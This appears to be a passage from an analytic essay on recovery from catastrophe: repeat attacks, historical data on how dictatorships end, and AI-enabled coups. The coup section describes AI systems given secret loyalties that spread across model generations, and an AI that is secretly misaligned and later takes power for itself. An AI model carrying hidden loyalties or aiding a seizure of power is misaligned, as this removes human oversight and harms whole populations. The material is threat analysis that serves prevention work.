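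An attack that killed everyone would be as final as any takeover. By MacAskill's estimates, another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take humanity's place. If each possibility has about an even chance, there is only about a one-in-four chance that nobody replaces us. Forethought therefore suggests that preventing extinction could be worth, for example, 75% less than it first appears, if the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation. But humanity would still not have recovered, and replacements might take hundreds of millions of years to appear, whereas a takeover would probably leave an AI civilisation in place at once. So the possibility of replacements is no reason to prefer a human-directed catastrophe.

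### The risk of another attack

How easily people could repeat an attack depends partly on which model the attackers used. A company can shut down or change a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy the model and run it in private.

Safeguards built into an open model give limited protection because people can easily remove them, as one commenter notes under Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* A collapse that shut down the world's data centres might remove the danger for a while. But copies of the model could survive on disks, and the survivors would be able to run them again as they rebuilt their industry.

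Even a small annual risk adds up. If the chance of an attack from which humanity never recovers is *p* every year, the chance of at least one such attack in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The first row of the table spreads Ord's 1 in 30 evenly over a century, and the other annual risks are invented.

| Annual risk | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
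| 0.034% (Ord) | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

An annual risk of 0.1% could arise even with a 98% chance of recovering from each attack, if attacks came once every 20 years on average. That 98% is far above the break-even points of 22% and 40% in the earlier examples. But the chance of recovering from every attack would fall below 40% by the 46th, after a little over 900 years.

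The annual risk could fall, however, if people developed better vaccines, detected outbreaks sooner or made dangerous materials harder to obtain. If it started at 0.1% and halved every decade, the total risk for all future time would be about 2%. Ord similarly thinks humanity can survive only a handful of centuries at the present level of existential risk from all sources, so it must either reduce that risk or eventually succumb. So the long-run chance of recovery from attacks depends heavily on what people do to prevent more of them.

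### What frightened governments might do

Some of the most effective ways to prevent another attack could do permanent damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, states have limited ability to stop individuals before they act, and the world has limited ability to stop states from acting dangerously. People's motives also vary so much that a few may want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a history in which a nuclear bomb could be made with just some glass, a metal object and a battery. Ordinary policing and deterrence would not be enough to prevent attacks in such a world.

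The Next Web (2019) lists the four responses Bostrom discusses: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Bostrom thinks protecting against the full range of such dangers would require closing both governance gaps. He sees this as a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations could outweigh it. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

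*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether we have to assume that technology will keep advancing. The scarcity of such people lowers the risk, but perhaps not by enough. If only one person in a billion wanted to kill everyone, that would still be about eight people. The world has been safe so far partly because they would probably lack the skill and resources, and capable AI could weaken that protection. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

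"Devastation" in Bostrom's hypothesis also includes disasters much less severe than extinction. By Rodriguez's estimates, humanity would very probably survive many of the disasters that Bostrom's measures are meant to prevent. Preventing them could still save billions of lives, but a world that accepted permanent controls to avoid a recoverable disaster might end up with a worse long-term future.

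Herd argues that obedient AGI would lead to a similar dilemma. He expects the first AGIs to obey the people in charge of them, because this kind of alignment seems easier to achieve and those people like power. He doubts that the first project would then stop everyone else from building AGI, since the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. More and more people would therefore control systems that can improve themselves, until someone ordered their system to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

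Several replies challenge that last step. One commenter argues that if the first attack wins, the first project should also have been able to stop its rivals. This objection doesn't defeat Herd's argument, because stopping them might be possible but very bloody, and cautious leaders might wait until someone worse acted. Another commenter doubts that attackers have such an advantage in most fields, but thinks biotechnology comes closest. That exception weakens the objection here, because this kind of attack would be biological.

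Herd notes that nuclear deterrence has worked so far, but with only nine participants. A commenter replies that more participants might make deterrence stronger, because everyone else would have a reason to unite against an aggressor. This is plausible for governments, which have territory to lose, but much less so for a small group that nobody can identify or that doesn't expect to survive. Another suggestion is that superhuman AI advisers would warn their users against a ruinous conflict and find ways to cooperate. Such advice would help people who had gotten into danger by accident, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted the disaster.

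After the discussion, Herd concluded that the world might survive for a time, but not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems. He hopes those governments will declare a global moratorium on developing more AGI, enforce it with their own systems and share the benefits. He also considers having a loose coalition of AGIs monitor everyone, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy, but doesn't know whether that is possible. Both proposals would leave a few people with enormous power over everyone else, and AI could help them keep it permanently.

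Some forms of monitoring don't carry this danger. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior US officials, about a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. The proposals include biological surveillance, which can mean looking for new diseases rather than watching what everyone does. Such measures might shorten an outbreak without giving a government much new control over its citizens. A monopoly on advanced AI would be much harder to reverse, because the people asked to give it up would have the most powerful means of refusing.

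Political damage could also follow a collapse. In the discussion of *Irrecoverable collapse*, one commenter worries that survivors would be more likely to build a global totalitarian state or to give AI worse values. Another replies that a global government needs advanced technology and a highly organised society, so a world that had one would already have recovered a great deal. Such a world would have rebuilt much of its economy, but it could still be ruled by a terrible regime.

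The reply also suggests that some less deadly attacks may pose a greater political danger than the deadliest ones. An attack that killed 99% of people would probably destroy the institutions and computing centres that a surveillance state needs, whereas one that killed 1% would leave them intact, along with billions of frightened people who might welcome surveillance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 98% chance of surviving an attack and rebuilding, but that in a fifth of those cases people accept controls they can never remove. The chance of recovery is then about 78%, and those controls account for roughly nine-tenths of the chance of not recovering.

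## How past dictatorships ended

Most dictatorships have ended, many of them within a generation, which is the best evidence that people can correct human rule. Hitler's regime was meant to last a thousand years and lasted less than thirteen. Franco's system barely outlived him, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power after about seven decades. But the end of a dictatorship doesn't complete a recovery, because another dictatorship may replace it. Past dictators also depended on the loyalty of a great many people and had foreign rivals, weaknesses that a future dictator might not share.

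### How long autocracies last

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identify 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. In their data, an autocracy begins when someone takes power without a reasonably fair and competitive election, or when an elected government stops its opponents from competing. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy, so one regime can have several leaders. Iran had no democratic period between 1925 and 2010, but they count two regimes there, the monarchy that fell in 1979 and the clerical system that followed. The second regime continued when Khamenei succeeded Khomeini.

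The median regime lasted 14 years. The median military regime lasted eight, as did the median personalist regime, in which a single ruler controls policy and appointments. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2% chance of ending in a given year, compared with about 13% for military regimes.

How long a country goes without democracy matters more for recovery than how long any one regime lasts, since several autocratic regimes can follow one another. Geddes and colleagues calculate that the median period without democracy is 28 years using one widely used set of democracy scores and 23 years using another dataset. Democracy is only a rough stand-in for recovery, but it is the one researchers have measured.

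Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year. Its half-life is then about 13.5 years, close to the real median, and it has a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If only half of all collapses lead to democracy, the country has a 2.5% chance of becoming democratic each year. The half-life of autocracy is then about 27 years, and there is an 8% chance that a century passes without democracy.

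Real regimes differ in how likely they are to fall, which makes very long rule more likely than it would be if they all faced the average risk. If half of all regimes have a 9% chance of falling each year and the other half have a 1% chance, the average is 5% at the start. The fragile regimes soon disappear, but about 18% of the original group last a century, roughly thirty times as many as if every regime had a 5% chance. The most durable dictatorships therefore matter more than the typical one for judging the risk of permanent tyranny.

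The risk of regime breakdown also varies over time. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016, including democracies. It counts a new regime after smaller rule changes than Geddes and colleagues do, so it finds nearly twice as many regimes where the two datasets overlap. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, but only 1–5% did so in any year between 1880 and the First World War. Breakdown was more likely in poor countries, during economic slumps, and in regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features. A full autocracy with an economy booming from AI would have none of these risk factors.

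### What replaced them

More than half of the regime collapses that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. Dictators also often lose power without their regime collapsing, so fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes brought democracy. The odds of democracy improved after the Cold War. Based on the record from 1990 to 2010, democracy would follow about two-thirds of dominant-party regime collapses and about half of personalist ones.

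When a dictatorship ended peacefully, because insiders changed the rules or the regime lost an election, democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the time. It followed less than a fifth of the time after coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions. Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between the countries, so peaceful endings may partly reflect conditions that already favoured democracy.

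Force contributed to more than 80% of the collapses of personalist regimes. Their rulers may refuse to leave peacefully partly out of fear, since 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power. A small group that seized power with AI would probably resemble a personalist regime more than any other type, so these figures, the least encouraging in the data, are the most relevant.

Democracy is less likely to follow a dictator's long rule than a shorter one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied what happened after the departure of leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, excluding monarchs and the Cold War period. A year later, the same regime was still in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country had become a democracy in 24%. Democracy followed 48% of shorter reigns. It followed only 8% of the time when the long-ruling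 leader was a personalist who had reached the age of 65. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that such rulers stay in power by weakening institutions and pushing competent officials aside, which leaves little to build a democracy on.

In their data, repression usually eased in the five years after a leader left, most of all after long personalist rule. That easing may only be a return to normal, because long-ruling personalist leaders tend to become more repressive towards the end.

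Newer research also finds that reform often fails. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports a finding that only about 40% of autocracies that start to liberalise become democracies. Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* counts 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025 and only 18 moving the other way.

### Four causes of collapse

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists four reasons past governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. These categories overlap, and most collapses involve more than one.

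Nazi Germany is the clearest case of a dictatorship ended by foreign intervention. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler, who faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Even his generals wanted more caution. Caplan thinks such regimes are prone to blunders like Hitler's because everything depends on one person's quirks and subordinates are afraid to report bad news. But Hitler's blunders ended his regime only because other countries were strong enough to defeat it.

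The Soviet Union and China both became less repressive after a dictator died. Stalin died in office in 1953 after 26 years in power. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, kept the basic system but killed far fewer people and released most of the forced labourers. Other leading communists removed Khrushchev in 1964 and suppressed public discussion of Stalin's crimes, though they did not bring back mass killing. In 1985 an ageing leadership chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms led to changes he could not control, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. In China, after Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

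A dictator's natural death in office seldom ends the regime. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examine all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. Their regimes were still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. When a regime did fall after a ruler's death, a new autocracy replaced it 70% of the time, so only about 4% of all the deaths were followed by democracy within a year. The people around a dead ruler had chosen to support him, and they usually agree on a successor quickly to protect their privileges.

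These numbers are consistent with the Soviet story because Khrushchev's succession counts as continuity in them. The same party stayed in power under much the same rules, but millions of people were far safer than under Stalin. A ruler's death can therefore bring a partial recovery that doesn't appear in data on regime change, although a later ruler can reverse it.

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. That average includes all the rulers whose opponents remove them early. The most secure dictators would gain the most, because many of them rule until they die. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among personalist leaders who had ruled for twenty years or more, death in office was the most common way to leave power, accounting for 40% of exits, and 50% among those aged 65 or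 over.

Technological and social change works more slowly. New ways of living and communicating can favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Spain is a more recent example. Franco won a civil war in 1939 and ruled until he died in 1975. In his last fifteen years, industry and tourism grew quickly, millions of Spaniards moved to the cities, and many others took jobs in the democracies to the north. King Juan Carlos, Franco's chosen successor, appointed a reforming prime minister from inside the regime. In November 1976 Franco's own parliament voted for a law that allowed free elections, and Spaniards voted the following June. It is hard to say how much of this was due to social change and how much to Franco's death. But his death alone would probably not have been enough, since regimes rarely collapse because their leader dies.

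Finnveden and colleagues divide internal rebellions into those that the regime's essential supporters start or permit, and those that succeed despite these supporters' resistance. Chile shows how much the supporters matter. In September 1973 its armed forces overthrew an elected government, and General Augusto Pinochet took power. His government's own constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should rule for eight more years, and about 56% of voters said no. On the night of the vote the commander of the air force, a member of the ruling junta, publicly acknowledged the defeat. By later accounts, the other commanders then refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. He handed the presidency to an elected successor in 1990 but commanded the army until 1998.

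Pinochet lost power without a rebellion, because he lost a vote and people whose obedience he needed would not help him ignore the result. The vote alone might not have removed him.

### Why Caplan thought succession was the weak point

Caplan writes about totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. In his view, totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the common explanation that these regimes declined because their economies didn't work, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

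A regime that wants to last must choose successors as committed as its founders. Caplan thinks the communists could have tried much harder to do this. For example, the Soviet leadership could have considered only hardliners when it chose a new leader in 1985, and Mao could have killed every suspected reformer, including Deng.

Successors lost their faith mainly because they could see a richer and happier world outside, which party elites were especially likely to see in person. A totalitarian regime could shield its future leaders from doubt by cutting off contact with other countries, but then it would stop learning from them and fall behind, until those countries could remove it at little risk to themselves.

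North Korea's regime chose isolation and has survived a severe famine in the 1990s and two transfers of power, from Kim Il-sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011. This partly supports Caplan, who mentions North Korea as a "hermit kingdom" and expects isolation to prolong a regime's life. But he also expects stronger neighbours to overwhelm a hermit state in the long run. North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea economically, yet its nuclear weapons and its ties to China have made any attempt to remove the regime extremely dangerous, which suggests that a regime can deter much richer rivals.

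The dilemma is also milder for ordinary authoritarian governments, which have lasted longer than totalitarian ones. Many give their citizens a reasonable standard of living, so contact with the outside world does little to demoralise them, and such a government might never produce a reformer like Gorbachev.

In a short summary for Econlib (2005), Caplan says he most fears movement towards world government and technology that solves the problem of succession. He doubts that better surveillance would make much difference, because totalitarian regimes were already stable while their leaders stayed committed, and the real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic screening might identify such people, and successions would be rarer if leaders lived longer. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if doctors had been able to keep them in peak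 condition for ever.

A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its elites would have no better society to compare their own with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could be nearly as stable. If a world government arises, Caplan expects it to begin democratically, and he warns that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could become an excuse for creating one. A mass-casualty attack would bring that danger. He also considers whether one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, but doubts that it could keep a monopoly on the technology for long enough. He made that judgement in 2008, before today's AI systems existed.

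Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall at all. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. The 250-fold gap between the last two mostly shows how much he relies on foreign rivals to prevent tyranny from becoming permanent.

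### Which causes depend on people whom AI could replace

Internal rebellion depends most directly on soldiers and officials. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that mass protests removed 24% of long-ruling leaders and coups another 10%. In the successful protests, the security forces usually either refused to protect the ruler or stepped in to remove him. Where they obeyed, the ruler tended to survive. Islam Karimov's forces used violence against protesters in the Uzbek city of Andijan in 2005, and he stayed in office until he died in 2016. In Burkina Faso, soldiers and police had already protested and mutinied in 2011, three years before demonstrations forced Blaise Compaoré to resign. Coups are also among the most common endings in the longer record of Djuve and colleagues, along with changes that rulers guide themselves. If AI did the work of soldiers and police, internal rebellion could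 become much less common.

Social change depends more on workers, because a ruler who needs engineers, managers and teachers has to educate people and usually has to let them learn from abroad, and they can strike or leave. Spain's economy could not have grown as it did in the 1960s without the new urban society that came with that growth. A ruler whose economy ran on AI would have less reason to tolerate educated workers.

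A ruler can die even if every subordinate stays obedient, but what follows depends heavily on the officials who choose the successor and on the people they can choose from. Foreign intervention depends least on the regime's own people. An automated army could make a country harder to invade, but rival countries would still exist.

As a further illustration, suppose that four-fifths (an invented share) of the 5% annual risk comes from disobedient soldiers, officials and workers. Replacing all of them would still leave a 1% annual risk, mainly from foreign powers and the ruler's own death. The regime would be far more durable than a typical dictatorship but still not permanent. Its half-life would rise from 13.5 years to 69, and its chance of lasting a century from 0.6% to 37%.

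We can't learn from history how low a dictatorship's risk of collapse would be without foreign powers, because no past regime ruled the whole world. Every regime in these datasets had neighbours that could invade it, trade with it, shelter its exiles or set an example. Collapses also spread between countries, as in 1848 and 1989. Caplan points out that the fall of the Soviet bloc is only one observation, so the record contains fewer independent cases than it seems to.

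Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is one of the closest examples of a regime without outside pressure. Djuve and colleagues date the regime's start to 1615. Finnveden and colleagues note that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was quite isolated, but that its government had reason to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The shogunate fell fifteen years later, after more than 250 years in power. One country's history is weak evidence, and Japan was never completely closed. Still, the shogunate lasted about eighteen times as long as the median autocracy after 1946, even though it relied on human soldiers and officials and its shoguns grew old and died.

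## A seizure of one state with AI

Many past dictators fell because soldiers or officials stopped obeying them. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes a state by relying on AI in place of human supporters, so there may be no soldiers or officials who could disobey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could happen even in established democracies, where ordinary coups are rare. Others could stop such a coup fairly easily while its leaders were still preparing it. Once it had succeeded, the people living under it would have little leverage, and recovery would depend mainly on other countries and on divisions within the ruling group.

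### How AI could replace supporters

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They think the people best placed to misuse these technologies are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that is loyal to one person. Even dictators have so far needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse orders. One of the report's examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry that helped force Nixon to resign ten months later. An AI system in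 the same job would refuse only if its developers had trained it to.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with AI. The executive could tell these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then build it into the one after, until armies and ministries were using systems that answered to the executive. There would be fewer colleagues to notice the plot and report it. If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 8%. With five people the chance is about 77%, and a plotter who needs only AI might not have to tell anyone.

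How well this would work is uncertain. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered existing demonstrations of deceptive AI basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. They also expect detection methods to improve. But they worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models and training data.

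The last danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. These copies would work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American employee, so they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people.

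The world has the equivalent of about 20 million full-time researchers. Estimates of one company's AI workforce range from a quarter of that size to 2,500 times that size, and Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible. If they are right, opposition parties, courts and rival agencies could no longer find experts able to match a plotter's AI lawyers and strategists. The plotter could also act before these institutions understood what was happening, because a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never sleeps does a month of human thinking in a day.

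These dangers make a seizure of power harder to reverse in different ways. A loyal AI workforce leaves people without a means of acting, because the rulers no longer need their labour or obedience. Secret loyalties in AI systems keep people from knowing that anything is wrong until it is too late, and a large lead in AI shortens the time they have to respond.

### From preparation to consolidation

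Davidson and colleagues describe separate scenarios for a government and an army, which can be combined into one. It begins when a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch. The systems will put the president's directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow the plan.

Reversal is still easy at this stage. The legislature can withhold money, a higher court can overrule the decision, and voters can elect someone who will have the systems retrained. The president may not be planning a coup. According to the report, a future usurper most plausibly starts out wanting much more moderate power, so there may be no plot to discover.

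Tension with a foreign rival then rises, and the army rushes to buy robots to replace human soldiers. The president insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but don't make clear which takes priority when the two conflict.

At this point reversal is no longer easy, even though nobody has yet broken the law. To restore the old check, the legislature would have to withdraw the robots in the middle of a crisis or pay for a human army alongside them. The danger could also arise well before the army is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues note that some past coups needed only a few battalions, provided they could keep other forces from intervening.

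Suppose the president now loses an election and orders the robots to keep the winner out of office. If they obey, undoing the coup will require either a fight or a split among the president's supporters. Some human officers may still object, and some workers may be willing to strike. But the president can replace the strikers with AI, then the remaining officials, and finally the allies who helped with the coup. After that, nobody inside the country can put pressure on the president by refusing to work or obey.

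The most useful time to intervene is therefore between the purchase of the robots and the illegal order. But opponents also have their weakest case then, because they have to persuade people to give up a military advantage to prevent an order the president hasn't given.

### How likely a small group is to end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives the most detailed recent estimates. It estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the probability that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is 11.5%.

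The figure combines nonplus's intuitive estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed intuitive estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistent guesses, but it doesn't supply new evidence. The ranges around the results are wide.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. nonplus assigns the most risk to two routes. In one, an autocratic state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8% of the risk, mainly because a government can notice when one of its companies is gaining too much power and step in.

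The 23% estimate includes the autocratic route, which does not have to involve a coup because the autocrat already controls a state. That makes it too high as an estimate of the risk from AI-enabled coups alone. It also leaves out cases where a group seizes one country but never controls the world's future, and omitting them makes it too low in that respect.

nonplus writes of people taking control of "humanity's future", which suggests something lasting, but the headline estimate does not specify that the control is permanent. This makes a large difference to the value of alignment. Take the first set of invented values from the break-even model, in which a takeover is worth 0.3 and a permanent tyranny 0.1, and suppose that solving alignment is responsible for all 23 percentage points. If nobody ever recovers from such control, alignment has to remove about 30 points of takeover risk to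 be worthwhile. If the world recovers half the time, it has to remove only about 15.

### Reasons to expect a better outcome

Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, discusses several objections to this kind of worry in *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice profile for 80,000 Hours. The most important for recovery is that power might stay spread out by default. AI may turn out to be less capable than expected, or rivals may catch up with whoever takes the lead. Nearly everyone who has power today, including most politicians, generals and business leaders, would lose from a coup and so has good reason to prevent one.

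This objection is strongest when a company leader is plotting the seizure, because the government would also lose power. It is weaker when the plotter is a head of government, who already commands many of the institutions that would have to respond. It also depends on people noticing the plot in time, and 80,000 Hours warns that they may be relying on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them.

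Would-be rulers may also avoid using AI if they suspect it is misaligned, for fear that it will turn on them once it has put them in power. Solving alignment would remove this deterrent, which is one way it could make human seizures of power more likely.

The deterrent works only if the misalignment is visible. Davidson and colleagues think a coup that relied on secretly misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. *New 80k problem profile* mentions a related objection, that most takeovers will involve both human and AI power-seeking and so will be hard to classify at the time. In such a case, the victims might waste their last chance to act by fighting the wrong opponent.

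Extreme concentration of power could also turn out less badly than people fear. AI might create so much wealth that powerless people lived better than today's richest, if their rulers allowed it. Rulers who were certain of staying in power would also have less reason to censor or torture, because much repression is meant to keep them in power. 80,000 Hours does not find this especially convincing, since spite and fanaticism would remain. But it complicates the earlier suggestion that the cruellest regimes may be the hardest to remove. A ruler with an obedient robot army might be both very secure and fairly mild, so recovery would be unlikely but failing to recover would do less harm.

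A monopoly on advanced AI might reduce other dangers. A developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce these risks without a monopoly, and that competing for one would encourage recklessness.

### Who could reverse a coup

The seizure of one state would leave the rest of the world free. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today and that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. A group that took over a government could still be far from controlling everyone's future, and other states could stop it. Davidson and colleagues also expect that outside powers could prevent coup leaders who controlled only one country from making their rule permanent. They add that those powers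 might instead sign non-interference treaties, which could themselves become permanent.

Outsiders may also decide that intervention is too dangerous. North Korea has deterred much richer rivals with nuclear weapons, and a regime with a capable AI army might do the same without nuclear weapons. If a foreign power did intervene and win, it might install its own ruler. Rival states are good at keeping one regime from lasting forever but much less reliable at returning power to the people who lost it.

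Recovery depends heavily on who else has comparable AI. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. NVIDIA, another American company, accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

A general who seized a medium-sized country would therefore start with little computing power. Suppliers could refuse to sell him chips, and if his systems ran in foreign data centres, their owners could switch them off. Someone who seized the United States would be in a far stronger position, with authority over the companies that own most of the world's computing power. Even this ruler would need Taiwanese factories for new chips until factories elsewhere could replace them. That would give outsiders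 some leverage, though the chips already installed would keep working. Davidson and colleagues also warn that rapid AI progress might give the leading country extreme dominance over all others, in which case a coup there could lead to control of the world.

Inside the country, the ruling group might be the best source of opposition. Its members could quarrel about policy, the succession or who gets what. In the past, a faction that wanted to remove a leader needed some of the army on its side. With an AI army, it would need control of the systems, and whether it could get that depends on how the group set them up. If the systems obey one person, the other members have no more power than anyone else, and they know the ruler can replace them. If major orders require the consent of several members, a member who changes their mind can at least obstruct the rest.

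Plotters might insist on such an arrangement because they fear each other. It would make the regime easier to reform, although only from within a group of perhaps 20 people. They would have to insist on it early, before one of them gained sole control.

On its own, legal authority is weaker than any of these. A court can declare the new government illegitimate, but the ruling has no effect unless someone acts on it. It could still help opponents coordinate. Foreign governments could recognise the elected president in exile, banks could freeze the state's assets abroad, and suppliers could treat their contracts as void. If some of the country's AI systems followed the law, a ruling might also change what they did.

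### Safeguards before and after a seizure

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups test whether it does both. Developers should also audit their models for secret loyalties and have security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with them. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

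Most of these measures are meant to prevent a seizure, and only some would still be useful after one. The table gives a rough assessment.

| Safeguard | How it helps before a seizure | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | It refuses illegal orders | It lasts until the ruler retrains the AI or rewrites the law |
| Audits for secret loyalties | They expose a compromised system before anyone deploys it | Past findings may tell opponents which systems to distrust |
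| Approval by several parties | No leader can retrain or redirect the systems alone | It works only if some approvers are beyond the ruler's reach |
| Several suppliers of military AI | A plotter controls a smaller share of the force | Uncompromised systems might resist or stand aside |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Insiders can report a plot safely | Very little, unless they can flee abroad |
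| Wide access to the strongest AI | Opponents can match a plotter's planning | It continues where others hold their own copies and chips |
| Data centres in other democracies | No single government controls all the computing power | They give foreign opponents the means to compete |

The safeguards in the bottom two rows are the most durable, because they don't depend on the institutions that the plotters have seized. A legislature that uses a company's best model over the internet can lose access in a minute, while a foreign government that has the model's weights and its own data centre can keep running it. But sharing weights that widely also makes theft and misuse more likely, so protecting against a coup this way could increase the risk of attacks.

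Human soldiers make up their own minds, at least to some extent, whereas thousands of copies of one model will tend to obey or refuse together. Buying from several suppliers helps only if the sound systems can and will stop a compromised one. Suppose each supplier's system has a 20% chance of being secretly loyal to some plotter. With one supplier, there is a 20% chance that a plotter controls the whole force. With three equal suppliers whose risks are independent, the chance that at least two systems are compromised falls to about 10%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 49%. If a third of the army is enough for a coup, using three suppliers is therefore riskier than using one.

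Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They still expect the protections to help, partly because some, such as government oversight or terms of service that a developer enforces technically, can't be removed by any one person. Others might prevent a tempting opportunity to seize power from arising.

However, government oversight works best against companies, and nonplus attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government. 80,000 Hours warns that more oversight of companies could make a power grab by officials easier. Letting a developer refuse military contracts restrains a president, but it does so by giving more power to the company's chief executive. Requiring both to agree restrains each of them but fails if they conspire, which is one of the two routes to which nonplus assigns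 the most risk. Guarding against that would require approval from a third party, such as a court or legislature, with enough technical knowledge to understand what it was approving.

### AI that can refuse its controllers

Anthropic has tried to build one of these safeguards into the character of its Claude models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants them to think and behave, Anthropic asks them to see themselves as some of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. One of the few things it must never do, whatever the argument, is help a group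 seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

The constitution says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on whether the law requires them. This goes further than following the law, which a ruler may change first. But the document covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models. A system built for an army, the kind that matters most in a coup, might have different rules.

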